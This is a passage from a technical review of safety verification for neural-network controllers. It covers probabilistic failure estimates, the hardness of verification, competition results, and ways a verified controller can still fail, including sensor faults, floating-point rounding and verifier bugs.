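1. A single move leads to the box from 1.5 to 1.9, and a double move to the box from 1.0 to 1.4.
2. From 1.5 to 1.9, a single move also leads to 1.0 to 1.4. A double move leads to 0.5 to 0.9, where the robot stops safely.
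3. In the box from 1.0 to 1.4, the policy stops below 1.2 and moves otherwise, so the method splits the box there. A double move from the upper part ends in a collision.

The upper part is reachable from only some starting positions, but the method uses the worst case for every position in the box. It therefore gives a collision probability of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16.8%, which is exact for starts at 2.2 metres or more and too high for closer ones. If the starting box is split at 2.2 metres, the analysis shows that starts in the closer half never lead to a collision.

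Bacci and Parker applied this to networks that balance a pendulum and a pole on a cart. They could calculate only seven steps ahead, which took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. The pendulum calculation produced up to 225,000 boxes.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) removed the time limit. Its method groups states by whether they satisfy a list of linear conditions, such as x + y ≤ 1, and calculates the highest failure probability that the grouped system allows. If this probability is too high, the method checks whether the real policy could fail that way. If not, it adds a condition that separates the states it had wrongly grouped.

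The method gives a lower and an upper limit on the worst-case probability of failure. For one network that stacks four blocks, it placed the worst-case probability of dropping too many blocks on the table between 17% and 19%, after about two hours. For several others, the lower limit was 95% or more, which proves that those policies are very unsafe. The method finished on 16 of 32 test cases within 12 hours. Five of the unfinished cases still had fairly narrow limits, but for ten the interval ran from 10% to 100%, which is almost useless for judging safety. The networks had two hidden layers of at most 64 neurons. Every state variable was a whole number, so the method doesn't yet apply directly to a robot with continuous positions.

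A simpler approach is to query the policy at every state it can reach and build the model from its outputs. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) does this for policies that choose actions partly at random. The network can be any size, but the states and actions must be discrete and the policy can't have memory. In a climbing game, a policy that always took its most likely action never collided with a falling object. When the same policy chose actions at random according to its own probabilities, it eventually collided with probability 1. Engineers therefore need to check the version of the policy they will use.

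### Weighting proofs by how often each task occurs

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, combine worst-case proofs with probabilities. They divide the possible starting states into cells and use reachability analysis to check whether a run from each cell could reach an unsafe state. They then weight the results by the operational profile, which is the probability that a task starts in each cell:

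P(failure) = Σ Gᵢ · Fᵢ

Gᵢ is the probability of starting in cell i, and Fᵢ is the failure rate there. Reachability analysis only gives a yes or no, so Fᵢ is set to 0 if the cell is proved safe and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the robot at the wall drives for four steps with ε = 0.2, and 90% of its tasks start between 2 and 3 metres from the wall while 10% start between 1 and 1.5 metres. Four steps are always safe from 1.9 metres or more, so the distant starts pass the worst-case check and the close ones fail. Counting every close start as a collision gives an upper limit of 10% on the probability of failure. If the errors were independent and uniform, the probability would be below 0.16%, because even from 1 metre the robot collides in only 1.6% of runs. The 10% limit is higher but, unlike the 0.16% figure, it holds for any errors within the bound.

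Dong and colleagues tested this on a BlueROV2, a small underwater robot that had learned to dock in a cage. For each of 500 starting states, they began the calculation with a box around the observed position to allow for sensor error. They used a faster version of POLAR that skips the polynomial approximation for every ReLU whose input never changes sign. This reduced the average time from 129 to 7 seconds and gave tighter bounds.

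The assessment needed the tighter bounds because the original POLAR accumulated errors so quickly that almost every starting box appeared unsafe, which would have put the failure probability near 100%. Any looseness in the verifier's bounds raises the estimated risk in this kind of assessment. Even the improved version gave a lower reliability estimate than ordinary random simulation. Dong and colleagues also report that the estimate was low in absolute terms, which they attribute to training that rewarded fast docking and ignored safety.

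The 500 starting boxes did not cover every possible start, so the overall figure is an estimate, not a guaranteed limit. The operational profile came from random starting points in a test tank and had stabilised by the end of sampling, which shows that the team had enough data about the tank. A robot that docks in a current could start from quite different positions, and the local results would then need different weights.

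### Choosing between a proof and a probability

The best argument for estimating a probability of failure is that worst-case proofs treat all violations alike. Marzari and colleagues point out in the PT-LiRPA paper that a single bad input, such as a one-pixel change, invalidates an entire region, even if that input almost never occurs. Regulators and operators also often set limits on accident rates, and a worst-case verdict of "unsafe" can't be compared with such a limit.

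A low probability of failure may still be unacceptable, though. The robot at the wall collides in only 0.46% of five-step runs, but if it approaches a wall 100 times a day, it will collide about once every two days, so I think it's right to reject this policy.

The more serious weakness is that the probability of failure depends on how errors are related over time, which is much harder to measure than their size. In the next table, individual errors have the same distribution in both columns, which differ only in whether the robot's sensor draws a new error at every step or keeps one offset for the whole run.

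| Collision by step | New error at every step | Same offset throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46% | 12.1% |
| 10 | 34% | 24.6% |
| 20 | 91% | 25.0% |

An engineer who assumed independent errors would underestimate the five-step risk by a factor of 26 if the real fault was a miscalibrated sensor. Over twenty steps, the same assumption would overestimate the risk, because an offset of less than 0.1 metres never causes a collision. More simulated runs would not correct either estimate, because they reduce sampling error but not the error from assuming the wrong kind of noise. A worst-case check covers both kinds of error, so the engineer doesn't need to know which one is present.

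Neither probability estimates nor worst-case proofs handle rare failures over long runs well. Random runs seldom contain such failures, and the over-approximations used in proofs become too loose to rule them out. Marzari and colleagues list this as an open problem in their survey.

I would rely on a probability of failure mainly when failures are tolerable at a stated rate, the observation errors have been measured over whole runs, and the target rate is high enough to test. A worst-case proof is much safer evidence when errors persist or an attacker can choose them.

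Engineers can also use statistics to bound the observation errors and a worst-case proof to cover every error within that bound. The robot at the wall never collides if every error is at most 0.1 metres. Suppose engineers use recorded runs, for example through conformal prediction, to show that the errors stay within 0.1 metres from start to finish in 99% of runs. Then at most 1% of runs can end in a collision, whether the errors within the bound are random, constant or deliberately harmful.

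## Which controllers are too large or complex to verify?

Existing verifiers can prove whole runs safe in the worst case for some networks with a few hundred neurons, on machines with up to twelve state variables. They fail on other networks of the same size, and they mostly cannot handle transformers, teams of robots or policies with memory.

### Why verification is hard in general

If k neurons could each be active or inactive under the noise, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, or about 67 million for 26 neurons and 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

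It is doubtful that any verifier can always deal with all of these combinations quickly, because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark made of such puzzles. Each is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes

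ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. If the network subtracts the outputs of all such neurons from 1, the result is 1 only when every clause is true. Another output can detect inputs that aren't exactly 0 or 1. A puzzle with 100 variables and 500 clauses fits into 700 hidden neurons.

A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for solving them, and such a method could also be used to solve every other problem in the large class known as NP quickly. Verification is therefore called NP-hard.

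Measuring the whole unsafe region is harder still. Suppose the network first rounds each input to 0 or 1, which two steep ReLUs per input can do almost perfectly. Each assignment of true or false to the variables then takes up an almost equal share of the input space. With ten variables there are 1,024 shares, so if 3/1,024 of the space is unsafe, the puzzle has three solutions. An ordinary verifier can stop at the first solution, but measuring the region means counting them all, which is #P-hard. Marzari and colleagues add that exact methods often split the unsafe region into so many pieces that they run out of memory.

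### What hardness means for one controller

These results are about the networks that are hardest to verify. They rule out a guarantee that a verifier will always finish quickly, but they don't show that a particular policy is hard to check. For example, when the robot is 2.4 metres from the wall and ε is 0.2, only one of the policy's two neurons is uncertain, so there are just two cases to check.

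The difficulty also depends on how a network expresses its function. In that noise range, the robot's other neuron always outputs y − 0.5. The expression

1.9 + ReLU(y − 2.4) − ReLU(2.4 − y)

gives exactly the same value, but it replaces one neuron that is always active with two that can switch on and off. Relusplitter, another benchmark in the competition, uses this idea to turn networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify.

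Training can make a similar difference to verification time. Sasaki and colleagues describe two networks, each with 128 hidden neurons, that steer a robot past an obstacle to a goal. One was trained on single states and the other on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

### Closed-loop results in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 closed-loop competition ran four tools on the same server. The table shows some of the results, all for networks that receive accurate observations. The number of control steps is the time covered divided by the control interval.

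| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Control steps | Tools that found a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | All four, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 500 | 50 | Three, in 7 to 11 s |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | 4 | 128 | 30 | All four, in 2 to 33 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 30 | CORA in 412 s, CROWN-Reach in 135 s |
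| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | CORA in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| CartPole | 4 | Not stated | 500 | CORA in 227 s, for a smaller starting region |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | None for the full starting region |

The tools also took less than half a second to settle each aircraft-advisory case they attempted, though they fixed the pilot's response in advance. Three of the tools found a violation by the airplane controller within 7 seconds.

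One tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its commands continuously instead of holding each one until the next sample. Under that assumption, it found a violation for a single pendulum that the other three tools had proved safe with sampled control, so a proof applies only to the control timing it assumes.

The limits have changed little in recent years. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, used the same twelve benchmarks and found that the returning tools had verified only one more case than in 2024. The 2026 verdicts were also nearly the same. Speed did improve, with JuliaReach cutting its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Because the benchmarks stayed the same, the results can't show whether the tools now handle larger networks.

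### What makes a proof expensive

The number of neurons alone is a poor predictor of how hard a controller is to verify. CROWN-Reach took 11 seconds to verify the unicycle controller and nearly an hour to verify the quadrotor controller, even though the unicycle's network has more than twice as many neurons.

A larger noise bound makes more neurons uncertain. At 2.4 metres from the wall, there is one case to consider if ε is below 0.1, two if it is between 0.1 and 1.9, and three if it is above 1.9. A wider range of starting states has the same effect. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only for a starting region a hundredth as wide as the full one in each of six variables, or a trillionth of the volume. CORA's region for CartPole was 40% as wide in each of four variables, or about 2.6% of the volume.

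Splitting takes more computation as the number of inputs grows. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting region into 1,024 pieces, even though it split only four of the twelve variables.

A verifier must analyze the network again at every control step. If just one neuron could be either active or inactive at each of 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ possible combinations. CartPole has only four state variables, but its controller acts 500 times in ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest this high frequency is why most tools fail on it.

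The machine's dynamics can also make verification difficult. A quadrotor's equations contain products of speeds, sines and cosines, which a verifier has to approximate in addition to the controller. The docking spacecraft follows simple linear equations, but Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verifying it to its speed limit, which varies nonlinearly with position. The speed limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the set of states CORA computed also grew very large.

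### Why success on image networks doesn't carry over

Tools that check a network on its own are tested on much larger networks. The next table compares some networks from the 2025 competition for these tools, which α,β-CROWN won.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 |
| Taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | 4 |
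| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 |

The image classifier has half a million times as many parameters as the quadrotor network, but the property being checked is much narrower. It covers only small changes to one image, in some cases to a single pixel, while the quadrotor check must hold throughout a region of flight states.

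A classifier check can also succeed with loose bounds if the correct label leads by a wide margin. In a closed loop, the looseness multiplies with each step. With plain intervals, the bounds at the wall grew by half per step, which may be harmless once but becomes a factor of 58 over ten steps.

### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy carries some numbers from one step to the next, so its action also depends on earlier observations. Suppose the robot at the wall applies its usual formula to the average of its last two readings, and starts at 2 metres with a reading of 2 metres in memory. Without noise, it moves to 1.25, 0.69, 0.45 and 0.42 metres, where it stops 2 centimetres short of the collision line.

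When the robot is at 0.69 metres, the reading in its memory is 1.25 metres. If a verifier allows any stored reading up to 2 metres, it must also check the case where the reading at this position is 2.0 metres. In that case, the robot would move 0.42 metres and crash. But no run can produce this combination, because the robot never moves more than 1 metre in a step.

A verifier for a recurrent policy must determine which memory states can occur, and these depend on the policy's own earlier actions. Marzari and colleagues see this as a central problem. Tracking position and memory together would solve it for the robot, which stores one distance, but a recurrent network may carry hundreds of numbers that have no physical meaning.

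Researchers have verified recurrent policies by reducing the policy's memory to a finite number of states or by assuming known equations of motion. Marzari and colleagues warn that both approaches may scale poorly. Most tools instead check the network over a fixed number of noisy observations, which leaves out uncertainty about the memory's initial contents. All the closed-loop benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 use networks without memory.

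### Policies that use cameras

The controller for a taxiing aircraft is one of the most thoroughly studied camera-based controllers, and proofs about it depend on heavy simplification. Katz and colleagues reduced the camera's colour images to 128 grey pixels. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, the originals had 200 by 360 pixels, so each grey pixel stands for about 560 original ones. Katz and colleagues also replaced their first image generator with a smaller one and assumed that the controller acts once per second.

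Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark with larger image networks. One network generates an image of the vehicle ahead, at up to 64 by 64 pixels, and a second estimates the distance to that vehicle. Together they have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Verifiers check whether the estimated distance is right, not whether a car would brake in time. A proof for a whole drive with a full-resolution camera would also need a reliable description of the images the camera could produce.

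### Transformers and robot foundation models

A transformer computes a weight for each part of its input and combines the parts using those weights. The weights come from softmax, a curved function, so splitting into cases by which neurons are active no longer makes the network exactly linear in each case.

The weights also depend on each other, since they always sum to 1. Suppose two parts both have the value 10 and each weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted average is always 10, but a verifier that treats the weights as independent gets a range from 8 to 12.

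Only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered the 2025 competition's benchmark of two small image transformers. The networks had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers had replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The noise was 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel. The networks classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, probably in part because of adversarial training rather than their size.

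Vision-language-action policies turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. They typically have billions of parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as these two transformers. Neither the 2025 network verification competition nor the 2026 closed-loop competition included such a policy.

Faster tools alone would not close this gap, because verification also requires a definition of an unsafe action. Whether it is safe to let go of a cup, for example, depends on the instruction and what is under the cup. Marzari and colleagues point out the further problem that transformers in general may take in histories of varying length. For now, a formal guarantee is more realistic for a simple speed or force limit applied outside the network.

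### Teams of robots

A system of several robots, each acting on its own observations, is much larger than a system with one. If each of five robots has four state variables, the system has 20. Dividing each variable into 32 pieces, as in the proof for the wall, would give about 10³⁰ cells.

Marzari and colleagues propose checking each robot separately and counting the team as unsafe if any robot can choose an unsafe action. This avoids the large joint calculation, but it doesn't suit every kind of danger. For example, two robots that meet at a narrow doorway collide only if both drive through. A separate check must either count "go" as unsafe, so that neither robot may ever pass, or count it as safe and miss the collision. Marzari and colleagues leave open when separate checks are enough.

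The closed-loop benchmarks avoid the problem of interacting learned controllers by fixing how the other vehicle behaves. In the cruise-control task, the car ahead brakes at a set rate, and in the aircraft task, the intruder follows a fixed course. A proof on these benchmarks shows that one learned controller is safe when the other vehicle's behaviour is fixed, but it doesn't cover two learned controllers that react to each other.

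### Smaller policies

An engineer can make verification easier by training a smaller policy, as He and colleagues did with a network of 26 hidden units. Every method they compared used the same small network, so the results don't show how much better a larger one would have performed.

Evidence from perception networks suggests that the accuracy lost by making a network smaller or simpler varies. Kaulen and colleagues list three traffic-sign networks that store all or almost all their parameters as +1 or −1. Reducing the images from 64 to 48 pixels across and halving the number of parameters lowered accuracy on German signs only from 96.5% to 95.3%. The third network, which used 30-pixel images and only +1 or −1 parameters, reached 81.5%. Its lower accuracy could come from the smaller images or from the fully binary parameters.

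Compressing a controller makes it easier to verify only if it removes something the verifier has to handle. Storing each weight with fewer digits saves memory but can leave just as many uncertain neurons. Removing neurons or inputs helps more directly, though with fewer inputs the policy may miss a small obstacle.

The proof also applies only to the compressed network, so the robot has to use that one. Suppose the compressed network's output never exceeds 0.95 metres per step, but an engineer wants to keep the original. If the two outputs never differ by more than 0.03 metres, the original's can't exceed 0.98. But proving that limit for every observation requires a verifier to analyse the large network after all.

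## How can a verified controller still fail?

A safety proof shows that the machine never enters the states engineers listed as unsafe, provided that sensor errors stay within ε, the machine moves as the model predicts, and the run starts in the stated region. If any of these conditions fails, the machine can crash even though the proof is correct. Arithmetic errors in the verifier or the machine's computer can also lead to failure.

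### The racing car and the reflective walls

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified neural networks that steer a small racing car through a hallway, then tested them on the real car. The twelve main networks read 21 of a laser scanner's 1,081 rays and chose a steering angle ten times per second. The car's top speed was about 2.4 metres per second. The safety property was that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre strip in the middle of the hallway would never come within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second run with one right-angle turn.

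The verifier, Verisig, split the strip into pieces and took an average of 1 to 2.5 hours per piece. It proved seven of the twelve networks safe. It ran out of time on four, and the software crashed on the remaining one.

The proofs assumed a perfect scanner, so ε was effectively zero. In the real hallway, some surfaces reflected the laser beams away, so the scanner reported no obstacle in that direction. Ivanov and colleagues ran each network ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times in the ordinary hallway. The table groups the networks by training algorithm (DDPG or TD3) and by whether Verisig found a proof.

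| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proved safe (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, no proof (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, proved safe (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, no proof (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

One of the verified networks steered the car into a wall in all ten runs in the ordinary hallway. According to the proof, the car should have stayed at least 0.3 metres from the walls.

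Ivanov and colleagues conclude from the covered hallway results that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the scanner works well. But the networks without a proof did about as well there, with 90% safe runs compared with 91% for the proved networks. In the ordinary hallway, the algorithm used to train a network predicted crashes much better than whether the network had a proof. Verisig could verify the two proved DDPG networks only in 2-millimetre pieces, whereas 5-millimetre pieces were enough for the TD3 networks. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs smaller pieces may be less robust to input errors, a difference that the verdict "safe" doesn't show.

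Removing five rays near the turn reproduced the crashes in simulation. Three of the verified networks then stayed safe in only 24%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. Neither training algorithm produced a network that could cope with such faults.

To cover missing rays, the noise bound would have to allow errors of several metres, because a missing ray looks like open space up to the scanner's 5-metre limit. Engineers could instead verify the network with any five of its 21 rays missing, but there are 20,349 ways to choose five. If only neighbouring rays fail together, there are 17 possible groups of five, although a different group could fail at each of the 70 control steps.

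### Errors in the model of the machine

The robot at the wall can tolerate some modelling errors but not others. If its motor moves it twice as far as commanded, it still never collides with a noise bound of 0.1 metres, because the policy commands a move of only half the observed distance to its stopping point.

Now suppose the motor is accurate but the computer takes one step to process each reading, so every command uses the previous reading. Starting 2 metres from the wall, the robot moves to 1.25 metres and then to 0.5. Its next command still uses the reading of 1.25, so it moves another 0.375 metres and ends up 0.125 metres from the wall. The robot collides on the third step even though its readings are perfectly accurate and the earlier proof covers every starting distance of 0.4 metres or more.

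Engineers can allow for some modelling errors by adding a disturbance to the equation of motion. If the robot can roll up to W metres too far after each move, its next distance is

x′ = x − u − w, with 0 ≤ w ≤ W.

A moving robot then stays more than 0.5 − ε − W metres from the wall, so it is safe exactly when ε + W ≤ 0.1. Allowing for 4 centimetres of rolling leaves only 6 centimetres for sensor error. A policy that tolerates 7 centimetres of sensor error without rolling would fail once the disturbance term is included.

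The delay is too large to treat this way. It made the robot move 0.375 metres when a fresh reading would have made it stop, and no policy with a 10-centimetre margin can tolerate that. The model has to include the delay by adding the previous reading as a state variable, which makes verification slower.

Sometimes researchers have to simplify a model because of limits in the verification tools. Ivanov and colleagues assumed that their car never slips sideways, because most tools could not handle the arctangent in the slip formula. They found that this made no significant difference to the model's predictions at low speed. But their model suits speeds below 5 metres per second, and the car can reach about 18, so the proofs would not apply to an actual race.

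The policy's own behaviour is also part of the model. *RAVE* points out that existing techniques require a known rule for the next state and a policy that always chooses the same action in the same situation, and that these assumptions may not hold in real environments. Other road users are even harder to model. A proof that assumes the car ahead brakes in a set way, as in the cruise-control benchmark, doesn't cover a driver who brakes harder. A model that allows any braking the other car is capable of would cover that driver, but the controller would have to keep a longer gap to pass verification.

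### Missing hazards and starting states

The racing-car property covers only collisions with the walls. A network could satisfy it and still run over someone standing in the hallway, and verification would not reveal the omission. The proof also doesn't cover a left turn, a start close to a wall or anything after the seventh second.

Engineers often shrink the starting region until the verifier succeeds, as with CORA's proof for CartPole. Such a proof is useful only if something prevents the machine from starting elsewhere, such as software that activates the controller only when the machine is inside the verified region.

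### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, whereas a computer usually stores numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits. In single precision, the next number after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) that the computer can store is 16,777,218. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give this example:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

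In single precision, the first addition rounds away the 1, and the result is 0. Double precision keeps more digits, so the result is 1. Subtracting before adding gives 1 in both, so the order of operations matters too.

An attacker could exploit this by adding 1 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴) to the speed of the robot at the wall. In exact arithmetic the added term is zero, so every proof still holds. On a single-precision computer it is 1, and the robot, which starts at 2 metres, drives 1.75 metres on the first step and hits the wall.

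Szász and colleagues hid similar triggers in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network classified 98% of images correctly in some computing environments and 0.1% in others. For one trigger on a graphics processor, the outcome depended on whether the software processed images one at a time or in batches of ten. All eight verifiers they tested missed a trigger based on numerical precision.

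Rounding can also invalidate claims about networks that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, changed the brightness of an image until a complete verifier could only just certify the network's answer. They then made tiny random changes to the permitted image closest to being misclassified, until rounding errors changed the answer. They had to search separately for each of five ways the same software can compute a layer, because each rounds differently.

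Such failures seem very rare in practice. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched three ordinary image classifiers and found false certificates only for perturbations between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the bounds people would actually certify (0.141 to 0.3), the search found none among ordinary test images. Murray then magnified the rounding errors by adding a million to each neuron in one layer of the digit classifier and cancelling it in the next. Accuracy hardly changed, but 24 of the 9,549 certified images now had a false certificate.

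These studies used image classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to controllers. With ε = 0.1, the robot at the wall is safe in exact arithmetic, but it can come arbitrarily close to the collision line, so rounding could carry it a few nanometres across. With ε = 0.099, it stays a millimetre from the line, far more than rounding could move it. Rounding is therefore a minor risk for a network that passes verification with some margin and comes from a trusted source, but a serious one if the source is untrusted.

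### Accounting for rounding

Many verifiers round their limits outwards so that the computed range contains the exact one. Szász and colleagues point out that this protects the proof about the real-number formula, but not necessarily the deployed network. That protection extends to the deployed network only if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations as the robot's computer. *TAO* (2025) notes that graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from run to run, and that preventing this slows computation and takes engineering effort.

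Murray instead adds an allowance for rounding to the certificate. The usual test requires the winning class to lead by more than Lε, where L limits how fast the lead can change with the input. The new test requires

lead > Lε + δ

where δ covers the rounding errors for every input within the bound. It takes milliseconds per input and certifies almost as many correct answers as before on four of the five tasks, with a larger loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It works for ReLU networks but not yet for curved functions such as tanh, which the racing car's networks used.

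Quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time, causes larger errors. If the robot stores distances from 0 to 10 metres as 8-bit whole numbers, neighbouring values are 3.9 centimetres apart and rounding adds up to 2 centimetres of error, a fifth of what the policy tolerates. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports that verifiers designed for floating point may not work for quantised networks. However, Jia and Rinard note that quantised networks can avoid floating-point problems, since whole-number arithmetic is exact.

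Another option is to verify the code that runs on the machine. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small programs with known answers. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and gave no answer on the rest. One test program computes x/(1 + |x|), which should never fall as x rises. In single precision it does fall, from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

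### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier can be sound in theory and still contain programming errors. These errors are difficult to find because nobody knows the right answer to most hard verification problems. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, so that any verifier that reported one of these cases as safe had to be wrong. They trained each network to fail on the planted inputs and to answer correctly on everything that a standard attack could find nearby.

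A verified controller can still fail if the verifier wrongly certified it as safe. Three well-known tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, have wrongly certified networks. The first two shared a software library that mishandled one type of layer with unusual settings, and its developers have since fixed the error. The cause in Marabou remains unknown. Engineers often run two verifiers and trust a result on which both agree, but running α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT together would not have caught the error in their shared library.

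The network verification competition adopted these tests in 2025. In the 2026 round, Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result each for α,β-CROWN and CORA, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT, and 955 for Agate, an early prototype. PyRAT and Vibecheck had none. These counts include claims of a violation without a valid counterexample, so they overstate how often a tool called an unsafe network safe.

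The organisers also now require a counterexample to be exact before it can overturn another tool's proof. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a small numerical tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same case could both count as correct.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof that a simpler program can check. For the robot's speed limit of 1.02, the proof can be a single number, the slope of 1 for the uncertain neuron. The checker only has to confirm that this slope is allowed and gives a bound of 1.00, without searching for the slope itself. With branch and bound, it must also confirm that the cases cover every possible reading.

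Engineers then need to trust the checker instead of the whole verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could have rounding errors too. *PICID* (2025) introduced a tool that writes proofs in a standard format, and more than 99% of the proofs passed their checks. The paper identifies only one checker for network proofs that had itself been formally verified, and it works only for small networks.

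Producing proofs takes extra memory, and according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), verifiers also have to switch off some of their time-saving techniques. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average but increased the verifier's running time by 7% to 20%. Ladner and colleagues regard mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

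Checkable proofs would especially help regulators, who could rerun the checker without trusting the manufacturer's verifier. The aviation sector has begun to consider formal methods for this purpose. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published a joint technical report on their use in "learning assurance". But a checker confirms only the calculation, so someone still has to judge whether ε, the equations of motion and the list of hazards match the real machine.

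### Detecting a broken assumption

Some of these assumptions can be monitored while the machine runs. The robot at the wall can't measure its sensor error directly, since that would require the true distance, but it can compare readings. If it moves u metres between two readings, then

y_t − y_{t+1} = u + e_t − e_{t+1},

so the change in the readings can differ from u by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.1, a difference of more than 0.2 metres proves that either the noise bound or the model of motion is wrong. A sensor that suddenly reports 10 metres would trigger this alarm at once. The monitor needs only a few arithmetic operations, but it must run before the policy acts on the reading.

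This monitor never gives a false alarm while the assumptions hold, but it misses constant errors. If every reading is 0.2 metres too long, the change between consecutive readings matches the robot's movement exactly until it hits the wall. Lowering the alarm threshold would not catch this error and would stop the robot unnecessarily. A second, independent distance sensor would help detect larger offsets. If it stays within 0.1 metres of the truth, the two readings differ by more than 0.2 metres whenever the first sensor is wrong by more than 0.3 metres.

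Monitoring would have been harder in the racing car's hallway. The car moves at most 24 centimetres between scans, so a reading that jumps from 1 metre to 5 is suspicious on a straight stretch. But at a corner, a working scanner also produces such jumps when a ray passes the end of a wall into the next hallway. To distinguish an opening from a reflection, the monitor would need a map and a good estimate of the car's position, and the car had only the scanner to provide that estimate.

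## Can verification guide training, or take over while the controller runs?

When a policy fails a check, engineers first need to find out whether the failure is real. They can replay the suspected sequence of sensor errors in simulation. If the machine collides, a more precise analysis won't help, and they have to change the sensor, the operating conditions or the policy. If it doesn't collide, the verifier's bounds may be too loose.

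The robot's failure at the wall with ε = 0.2 is real, because five readings that are each 0.2 metres too long make it collide when it starts 2 metres away. A sensor with errors of at most 0.1 metres would prevent this, as would a rule that the robot starts at least 1.9 metres from the wall and brakes after four steps. The engineers could also move the policy's two bends from 0.5 and 2.5 metres to 0.6 and 2.6. A moving robot would then stay more than 0.6 − ε metres from the wall, so it would be safe for ε up to 0.2. But with accurate readings it would stop 0.6 metres from the wall, which may be too far for its job.

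### Retraining on counterexamples

Nobody can adjust a large network by hand like this, but further training can do it. The usual loop has five steps:

1. Train the policy until it performs well.
2. Verify it, and stop if it passes.
3. Trace each failure back to a point where the policy could still have avoided it.
4. Train the policy further, with some episodes starting from those points.
5. Return to step 2.

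*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) builds such a loop for decision trees. These policies choose an action by comparing one state variable at a time with a threshold, so they divide the possible states into boxes with one action each. The verifier splits the set of reachable states along the borders of these boxes and moves each piece according to its action. It over-approximates the motion, so some failures it reports may be false alarms.

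König and colleagues traced failures back ten steps for CartPole and to the start of the run for Mountain Car, where a failure means not reaching the hilltop within 200 steps. Half of the new training episodes started from the states they found. For comparison, they ran the same loop with only ordinary starting states.

| | Before the loop | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
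| CartPole: average steps proved safe, out of 200 | 63.8 | At least 92.7 | At least 85.2 |
| Mountain Car: runs that ended with a full proof | None | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

Much of the improvement therefore came from training further and keeping only versions that did at least as well in verification. Counterexamples mainly sped up the improvement. On CartPole, two rounds with them achieved as much as ten without. The table may understate their benefit, because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 CartPole runs with counterexamples and in 26 of the 48 without. The verifier did not prove any CartPole policy safe for all 200 steps. The average CartPole reward fell from 496 to 423 with counterexamples and to 477 without. On Mountain Car, it rose from 84 to 92 in both cases. König and colleagues think the CartPole reward probably fell because the extra training episodes ended at step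 200, whereas the reward counts up to 500 steps.

Ordinary training would rarely encounter some of these failures. One CartPole tree earned a nearly perfect reward, and when König and colleagues tested it on 100 million random starting states, only 12 led to a violation within 200 steps. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a state.

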